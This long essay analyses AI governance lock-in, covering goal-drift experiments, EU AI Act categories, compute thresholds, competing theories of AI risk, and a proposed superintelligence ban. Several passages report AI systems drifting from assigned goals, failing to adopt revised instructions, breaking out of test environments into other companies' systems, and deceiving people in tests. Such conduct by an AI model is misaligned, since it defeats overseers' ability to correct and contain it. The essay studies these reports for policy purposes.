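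They nonetheless favour an alliance of democracies under an interim arrangement, because its members could restrain each other. A footnote in another copy of the note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), gives an example in which each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.16% (0.2⁴), assuming that the leaders go wrong independently. One commenter objected that voters in different democracies might come to act as a single political community, which would create a single point of failure. An alliance would therefore weaken external checks and rely on internal checks that might all fail together.

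### How well does the argument hold up?

Rivals may not wait for one project to become dominant. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a country developing superintelligence would probably come into conflict with its adversaries, and that fear of such a conflict might deter it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI could pull far enough ahead of the rest of the world to dominate it. He adds that immortality does not lead to a takeover, since immortal beings could keep competing with each other.

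The persistence of rivals is a serious problem for the world government scenario, but less so for *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes that most major powers have already agreed to create the institution. Rivals might also coexist without bringing much change. MacAskill argues that if technology made territory far easier to defend than to conquer, each power could keep what it had indefinitely.

Political choices partly determine whether rivals persist. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in while neglecting the institutions that prevent empires and sustain a variety of values. Hanson worries that such institutions could backfire, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself lock in one set of them.

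People may also refuse to let an AI system decide what their constitution means. Negotiators sometimes settle on vague wording because they cannot agree on anything more precise, and each side would then be reluctant to accept a machine's reading as final. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a more limited arrangement, in which states' AI agents follow their instructions except when that would breach a designated treaty. The treaty could keep the usual clauses on amendment, withdrawal and expiry, and could let an arbitral body settle what it means. Governments could then have AI enforce an agreement without giving up control over its interpretation. But some rulers will want more permanence than this. MacAskill points out that attempts to hold on to power or entrench an ideology are common throughout history.

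The founders may also specify the wrong goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that when a system changes after learning new facts, it can be hard to tell whether it has drifted or responded sensibly. An institution determined to avoid drift could shield its systems from troubling arguments and, at the extreme, halt progress in philosophy and technology, but then it could not discover that its original goals were mistaken.

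*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could credibly commit to restraint in its use of AI, finds a similar conflict with safety. Researchers often consider the ability to modify an AI system's goals necessary for preventing accidents, but developers would probably have to suppress that ability to provide a guarantee that lasts across generations of AI. Mistaken goals therefore make lock-in more dangerous without making it less feasible.

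The evidence is mostly theoretical because nobody has built AGI, and researchers can only test whether much weaker systems keep to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while news and stakeholder messages pushed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but the newer models did not, apart from minor fluctuations. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes drift in longer tasks, where agents act over hundreds or thousands of steps. An agent may lose track of what its goal refers to, or the goal may be missing from the information it is working with.

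These experiments are very far from a regime that lasts a million years. They give some support to resetting AI systems, since a fresh copy would not inherit a flawed record, but an agent on a long task needs some record of what it has done. Hanson's doubts are broader. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values, and that software deteriorates although it could in principle last forever. None of these had the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues describe, so they do not show that the safeguards would fail, but nobody has a working example of the safeguards.

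### If only partial lock-in is possible

Permanent lock-in requires every step of the argument to hold. Partial lock-in, in which AI makes a regime much harder to change for a few decades or within one country, requires much less. It could still remove most of the benefit of being able to revise a rule, because corrections would be possible but very difficult. AI enforcement could also hide the need for corrections. Officials who refuse to apply a bad rule help reveal that it is bad, and AI systems might never refuse.

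AI could also make some rules easier to change. QWERTY persisted partly because typists could not easily learn a new layout, whereas governments that amended a treaty could give the new text to all their AI agents at once. This would work only if the agents followed the new text. In a similar test, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting did much better. If AI systems that enforced a law failed in a similar way, they could entrench the old rule by accident, even without a dictator or a world government.

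A country could also bind itself without a global regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could enable countries to make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation also hurt them. Later governments would be unable to withdraw the commitment.

Partial lock-in is less harmful if the right people can still amend the regime. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the same methods as building a permanent dictatorship, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether those in charge could later remove the exceptions. A time limit is also weak if those in charge can override it. If the officials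 who run a ten-year regime also control the AI systems that are supposed to end it, they can use their time in power to arrange a twenty-year extension.

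## What happens when rules are tied to one technical picture of AI?

A regime can go out of date even if no AI systems guard it. If its definitions describe the AI of one period and developers then build something different, the rules stay in force but apply to the wrong things. The EU's AI Act almost had this problem before it became law, and the compute thresholds in European and American rules may now be developing it too.

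### Sorting AI by purpose

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, the EU would ban some uses, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams or checking travel documents, would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The vast majority of systems, including spam filters and video games, would face no new requirements. The proposal also offered a "single future-proof definition of AI".

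This scheme assumed that each system has a purpose its maker knows in advance. Large language models do not fit this assumption, because one model can suggest a diagnosis, write a story and produce code. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) argues that such models made the original categories incoherent, since the same model was high-risk in one setting and low-risk in another. He uses the episode to criticise the view that broad wording is enough to keep a law up to date. Officials can interpret a broad term to cover a new product, but that does not help when the whole scheme depends on an assumption that is no longer true.

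The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first official response came that November, when Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a compromise draft exempting general-purpose systems. The draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article stating that these systems have no "intended purpose", so that selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

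*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how legislators then reversed this position in stages. During 2022 France pressed for separate treatment of general-purpose models, and by the end of the year the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. The European Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Under it, providers of general-purpose models must document them, with lighter duties for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks.

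### Adaptation or luck?

Schrepel, who has also measured how adaptable the EU's digital laws are, thinks the EU was able to replace the AI Act's basic design only because it had not yet adopted the Act. If the EU had adopted it before November 2022, he argues, the original design would have become hard to change before general-purpose models became commercially important.

Uuk gives a more favourable account. He works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape the new provisions, so he has a stake in their reputation. He argues that legislators revised the draft as the technology changed, and created institutions that can keep refining how the law works. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. The detailed duties are in a voluntary code of practice, which is easier to update than the Act. But the code gives companies less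 legal security, because only formal technical standards create a presumption that a company has complied, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

The EU redesigned the Act before adopting it, as Uuk describes, which fits Schrepel's argument. The institutions created since then can refine duties within the new design but cannot replace it. Uuk is right, though, that the problem was known before ChatGPT. The Council's 2021 draft shows that officials understood that general-purpose AI did not fit the Act and chose to leave it out. They lacked the political pressure to act on what they knew, and a faster negotiation might have turned the exemption into law.

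Nobody can test Schrepel's claim about what would have happened after an earlier adoption. The EU did reopen the Act within two years of adopting it, so an adopted law can still be corrected. But that revision, the Digital Omnibus, mostly moved dates and added prohibitions, which is a much smaller task than replacing the Act's categories.

The rebuilding was also partial, because intended purpose still determines which systems are high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from 2026 under which a system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose is among the uses the Act lists. The Commission has tried to adapt this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If several agents work together towards a high-risk purpose, the draft treats them as one system. This stops companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts, but it still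 depends on someone being able to say what the combined system is for.

### Why lawmakers count training compute

The Act's new chapter on general-purpose models introduced its own technical picture of AI. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same number.

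Developers can estimate this number before they start. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of text) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the EU's threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act relies on this kind of planning. Developers have to reserve computing power well in advance, so they should know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

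*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives further reasons why compute became a proxy for ability. Models have improved predictably as developers used more compute. It is also possible to measure compute, detect its use and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips it requires.

A high threshold also keeps the number of regulated models small. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's presumption would therefore cover about eighteen models, while the American threshold would cover three.

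Those figures are outside estimates and may be incomplete. The three largest were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. They did not include Anthropic's Mythos, although its reported ability to find software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos may have used less compute, or outsiders may not know how much it used, since a developer can measure its own training run much more easily than the public can.

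### What training compute misses

Training compute leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A developer can improve a model's answers by having it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference compute. The second model would be below both the European and American thresholds. None of the existing threshold regimes compared in the paper bases a duty on inference.

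*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two kinds of computation:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If the weights *a* and *b* are equal, a model trained with 100 times less compute than another gets the same score if it uses 100 times more compute at inference. The paper describes this measure as imperfect. It would also lose much of training compute's advantage as a measure, because users may decide how long a model works on a problem after its release. Someone would have to choose the weights, which could go out of date just as a threshold can.

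Developers can also produce capable models without a large training run of their own. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so it can change what a model does while adding little to the model's total training compute.

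Systems made of many agents create a different problem, because the threshold applies to a single model. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and runs a thousand copies that divide up a task and check each other's work. The group may be able to do things that one copy cannot, but its training compute is still 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed threshold even if developers used none of these methods. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, so that each year developers need a third as much compute to train a model of the same ability. A model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take this much two years later:

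10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10²³. The result depends on the assumed rate. If efficiency doubled each year, the two-year figure would be 2.5 × 10²⁴, and if it improved tenfold a year, the figure would be 10²³. The EU's negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023, so by December 2026 it would be off by a factor of 8 at the slower rate and 1,000 at the faster one.

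New York's legislators tried to deal with one of these gaps by naming a specific technique, distillation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, a draft of the RAISE Act included a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS points out that this category would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways, which is probably why the legislators removed it.

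### Thresholds as a first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

This criticism is strongest when compute alone determines which models the law covers. A compute threshold does less harm as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, with the final decision based on better evidence. Compute then needs to correlate only roughly with danger, as long as the regulator can correct the errors.

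The AI Act works partly in this way, since its underlying test is what a model can do and compute serves as evidence. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. In its guidance on agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, although it describes its views as preliminary.

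California's SB 53 depends more heavily on its numerical threshold. CSIS describes an abandoned version that would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers might pose a catastrophic risk, but only a new law could have brought those developers under the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the earlier SB 1047 partly because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, though it demands much less of developers.

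The threshold is a filter that depends on the checks that follow it, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes the Commission as under-resourced for those checks. The Commission can feasibly correct the threshold one model at a time for a few unusual cases, but if inference and distillation make exceptions common, it will have to assess many models that the filter was meant to exclude from review.

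### Should the threshold go up or down?

People who agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is outdated can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the law aims to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. A model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because newer models are more capable. At the threefold annual rate, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years.

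If the law instead aims to cover only the most capable models of the day, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold would have to rise 64-fold over three years, to 6.4 × 10²⁶, which is about 1,700 times the figure that the first aim requires.

There is also a reasonable case for the second aim, because society gains experience with older models. CSIS suggests that legislators might raise the threshold to 10²⁷ if models at 10²⁶ went for months without serious incidents. Article 51 does not settle which aim should prevail. Its reference to "algorithmic improvements" could justify lowering the number, but its requirement that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art" could justify raising it.

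Proposals for international agreements differ even more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a compute limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that thousandfold gap equals about six years of progress.

### The power to amend the EU's threshold

The AI Act gives the Commission a delegated power, meaning that it can change specified parts of the law without new legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission does not seem to have used this power to change the threshold, since the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original 10²⁵. That text includes the Digital Omnibus, so the Parliament and the Council also left the number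 unchanged when they reopened the Act.

The Commission has considered a change for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models might cross the threshold within months.

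The number of regulated models may soon strain the AI Office. In an interview published by United Daily News (聯合新聞網) in September 2026, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel predicted that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the next few years, and said it was unclear how the Commission would supervise them all.

The Commission already has the power it needs, so legal entrenchment does not explain the delay. Disagreement about direction may be part of the reason, because any new number would favour one view of what the law is for. Companies also want to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend months training it. The Commission may yet act, and a cautious review is not evidence of permanent lock-in. But the case shows that a power to amend helps little while the people who hold it cannot agree when to use it.

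### Regulating developers instead of models

Another response is to regulate the companies that build models instead of trying to find the right threshold for each model. LexisNexis' 2025 analysis listed developer-focused governance among the possible alternatives. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research in a year and require it to manage the risks of everything it builds, including models it uses only internally and systems that combine many agents. A company could not escape the law by switching from large training runs to more inference, because that spending would still count.

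Some American bills contain parts of this approach. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and the final RAISE Act has the same condition. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would apply to developers that spent more than $100 million on compute for their models over the previous year and more than $5 million on the model in question.

Revenue is a poor measure of a company's ability to build dangerous models. A start-up could raise billions from investors and build one before it had any sales. A threshold based on research spending would cover that company, but not a small team that fine-tuned a powerful model it had downloaded for free. Companies might also divide their work among subsidiaries, so legislators would need rules on when to count related firms together. Newsom's worry about small, specialised models applies to developer-based rules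 as much as to compute thresholds.

How a law combines its tests may matter more than which test it uses. SB 53's main duties apply only if a model is above 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer is above the revenue limit. A rich company whose best model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and relied on heavy inference would therefore be exempt from them. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would cover that company, but it would also cover some firms that pose little danger. The draft Chinese export list uses tests of this either-or kind.

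## What happens when an institution is built around one theory of AI risk?

A theory of risk determines what officials look for in the models a rule covers. It can be harder to correct than the compute threshold that determines which models are covered, because a theory is rarely a single number that someone can update. Five theories are common in debates about AI, and people who hold different ones tend to want different institutions.

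### Five theories of what could go wrong

Some people mainly fear loss of control, in which developers build AI that nobody can stop or correct. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that companies are trying to build superintelligence without understanding how their current models work. Even if one company found a way to control it, nothing would stop another from building it without such controls. He therefore wants an international ban, with inspectors who track chips and data centres. This is feasible because one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed for advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the chips, and satellites can see the largest data centres. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, have drafted a similar treaty. But inspectors who count chips would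 learn nothing about a lender whose small model unfairly rejects applicants. Miotti also warns that monitoring might become impossible within years if superintelligence comes to need far less hardware.

If the main danger is deliberate misuse, a security agency that tests models before release makes more sense. Its staff would measure uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to make a pathogen or break into a computer network. These tests measure what a malicious user could do with a model, so they could miss a model that causes harm when nobody asked it to.

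A third group treats AI as a product that can be faulty or discriminatory, and would leave it to the regulators who already oversee medicine, banking and employment. In September 2026 all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American framework that favours this approach and discourages new AI-specific regulators. Forkast quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that governments should not treat every technology as a "first-of-a-kind policy problem". Industry regulators measure error rates, accidents and differences in how a system treats groups of people. They are poorly placed to deal with a kind of harm that has never happened or that belongs to no particular industry. According to the newsletter AI Central, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, dissented at the same meeting and wanted a body to test powerful models before release,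 modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower danger she calls "accumulative" risk. Manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust could each weaken society a little, until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. An institution designed for this risk would need to follow trends across many fields, such as market concentration and trust in the news. It would be slow to notice a sudden catastrophe caused by a single model. It would also struggle to justify intervening, because no single measurement would look alarming.

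Finally, some people most fear defeat by a rival state. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This view favours defence ministries and export controls, and its main measure is the lead over China. A 2025 Senate bill, as summarised by BillTrack50, would have set up a temporary defence committee to study artificial general intelligence. Officials who track that lead may treat every safety delay as a loss, and they have little reason to look for dangers in their own country's systems.

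These theories are compatible, and most experts believe more than one of them. Problems arise when a government can afford only one serious institution and has to decide its purpose.

### How a theory becomes fixed

Suppose a law defines a reportable incident as one in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. Companies report escapes, and the agency hires investigators who understand them and design tests for the warning signs. After three years, the agency has a large database of escapes and uses it to request a bigger budget for preventing them. If chatbots have meanwhile made millions of people more isolated, the database contains no record of it. This can happen without anyone at the agency being biased, because they are all responding sensibly to the evidence collected under the law's definition.

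A broader definition helps only if the rest of the institution matches it. According to Congress Docket, the 2025 Senate bill S. 2938 would define "adverse AI incidents" to include loss of control, adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. But it would give the work to the Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The department's scientists know much more about weapons than about civil liberties, so they would probably develop the tests for weapons risks first.

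A theory of AI risk can also become entrenched outside government, through the tests that private auditors apply. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members published in June 2026, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license private auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) explains that these auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate for catastrophic risks, whereas auditors under Illinois's law check only whether the company follows its own safety plan. The federal audit would be more demanding, but it would also give a new licensed profession a stake in keeping the focus on catastrophic risks.

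### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both measures.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same morning and its president announced "the AGI era", so the ban could arguably have covered a product that had just gone on the market. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando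 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the definition to AI that *exceeds* human performance across most domains, or that can destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government".

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The weapons provision comes from the theory of misuse, but most of the bill rests on the theory of loss of control. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, and a regulator who read the list broadly could apply it to models people use today.

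Under the bill, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and other people could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this penalty would force the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

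Supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence point to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. Sanders's office says that AI companies promised to pause if their technology became too difficult to operate safely, and then did nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Some people inside the companies agree with Sanders. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

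Option value is also an argument for the ban. If the sponsors are right about the danger, a permanent ban keeps more options open than permission would, because Congress can repeal a law but nobody can reverse human extinction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, shares the concern about safety but opposes the permanent ban. AI Central reports that he considered it too broad and preferred a regulated pause with an independent safety authority. He was responding to the announcement of 3 September, and the narrower definition may partly address his concern about breadth, but it does not address the objection to permanence. The safety authority could permit more as researchers learned how to control advanced systems, whereas only new legislation could loosen the ban, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The evidence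 for changing the law might also be hard to obtain, because researchers could not study the prohibited systems and would have to draw conclusions from weaker ones.

The bill's temporary pause might last longer than its sponsors expect. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would continue until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. A Senate that refused to confirm a secretary could therefore prolong the pause without voting for it. Sanders's earlier bill on data centres went further. It would have stopped construction until Congress passed AI safety legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce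 bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Anyone able to block that legislation could have kept the moratorium in place.

None of this is close to becoming law. Both versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were still in committee in November, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Democrats will then control both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has urged them to make the ban a priority from the first day. Trump could veto it, and in September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

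### How quickly a mission can change

Two government institutes changed direction in 2025 without any legislation. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to test for security risks, assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

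These changes were easy because neither institute had a founding statute, so a minister could redirect it by announcement. They are evidence that an institution's first theory of risk does not always last. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on ability, cost, security and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. One would expect such measurements from an institution concerned with a rival state.

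The institutes' practical work changed less than their names did. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is useful for either safety or security, and the same specialists can run it. Britain's institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The changes were fairly easy because they moved the institutes between theories that require similar skills. Turning either institute into a regulator of hiring discrimination would have required different staff and tests.

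If one minister can correct an institution's mission, the next can also make it worse. Neither government announced its change in response to a finding that biased systems were doing less harm. An institution that follows political priorities this closely may never entrench its theory of risk, but it may not improve that theory either.

### One institution or several?

Having several institutions is one way to avoid depending on a single theory. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international organisations to compare this option with a single global body for AI.

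A central body would have more power than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Centralisation also saves money and scarce expertise. If ten organisations work on AI, each needs its own machine-learning specialists, and poorer countries cannot afford to attend all the meetings.

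A central body takes a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks also slowed as more countries joined them. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one target and the features that keep it stable can prevent it from adapting. If it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later and better proposals, and even if it survives, it can do little itself and obstruct those proposals.

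Similar concerns apply to national institutions. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column about the Sanders–Casar bill, accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous but warns that a single cabinet department with the power to decide which systems may proceed would become politicised.

Cihon and his co-authors note that a system of several institutions fails to adapt only if all of them fail to adapt at once. How much protection this gives depends on how different the institutions are. If three agencies each have a 30% chance of missing a new danger and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7% (0.3³). If they hire from the same university departments and run the same tests, that chance could be close to 30%. A government that pays for three agencies with the same theory of risk may therefore get little more protection than one would provide.

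Institutions with different aims can also work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that contribute to climate change. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment to phase them down. AI agencies could easily come into similar conflict. For instance, a consumer regulator might require a company to publish details of a model's weaknesses while a security agency wants to keep them secret.

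Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than having many separate bodies. They expected governance to remain fragmented for some time and advised monitoring whether the separate institutions were learning to coordinate. Their evidence comes from trade, labour and the environment, where problems usually develop over years. If AI becomes dangerous much faster, delays will matter more under either arrangement, because a central body is slow to get started and separate bodies take time to resolve their disagreements.

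### Why every regime needs some theory

A defender of single-theory institutions could reply that nobody can regulate without a theory. Inspectors need to know what to look for, and companies could not tell from a law against "harm from AI" what they had to do. An agency that spreads its resources across every theory may also be unable to act on any of them. Suppose it has 100 staff and needs at least 40 to run a useful testing programme for one kind of danger. If it divides them equally among the five theories, each gets 20 people and no programme works. If it assigns 40 to loss of control and 40 to misuse, those two programmes work, and about seven people remain to watch for each of the other three dangers.

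This reply is largely right about what the institution can act on, but it does not justify ignoring risks outside the chosen theory. Seven people cannot regulate a labour market, though they can collect complaints, read research and report that a neglected danger is growing. Their work is useful only if someone outside the main programmes receives it and can move money in response. Otherwise, the managers of the two large programmes will decide whether the evidence justifies shrinking their own programmes.

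## Do licences and thresholds protect today's leading firms?

Officials who run a programme have reasons to keep it going, and the companies it regulates may too. If a rule costs a leading AI company little and its challengers a lot, the company may defend the rule long after it has stopped reducing danger. How likely this is depends partly on the kind of duty the rule imposes.

### Licences, registration and audits

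A licence is permission a company needs before it can act, and the regulator can refuse it. Registration only requires a company to identify itself and perhaps pay a fee. An audit duty requires a company to hire an outsider to check its conduct, but the company can usually keep operating during the audit.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines registration with audits. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement mainly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act does not let officials reject it because they think a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a licence that depends on safety. Yearly audits, which check whether a company has followed the Act and its own safety framework, start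 in 2028.

A licence can protect incumbents more than other rules can, because it can keep a challenger out altogether. Even a successful application takes time, and an established company can sell its existing products while it waits. A treaty that let only one international project build AGI would be the extreme case.

Registration has a smaller effect, though its fees can still favour large firms. Illinois charges each large developer a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the law, and the Act does not specify whether that share depends on revenue. If the state spent $4 million a year and divided the bill equally among four companies, each would pay $1 million regardless of its size.

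Audits have a fixed cost, and whoever decides what they should examine gains influence. Illinois requires safety frameworks to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Because the industry is so concentrated, a few leading companies will probably form much of that consensus. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, advised the people drafting frontier AI rules in both the United States and Europe. The leaders may also be paying for some audits already, since the six companies in the White House accord have promised independent audits. If so, a legal duty to be audited would raise their costs less than those of a rival that had made no such promise.

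Qualified auditors may be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough. The law firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. A company that already has a large compliance department will find this easier than one that crosses the threshold later and has 90 days to comply.

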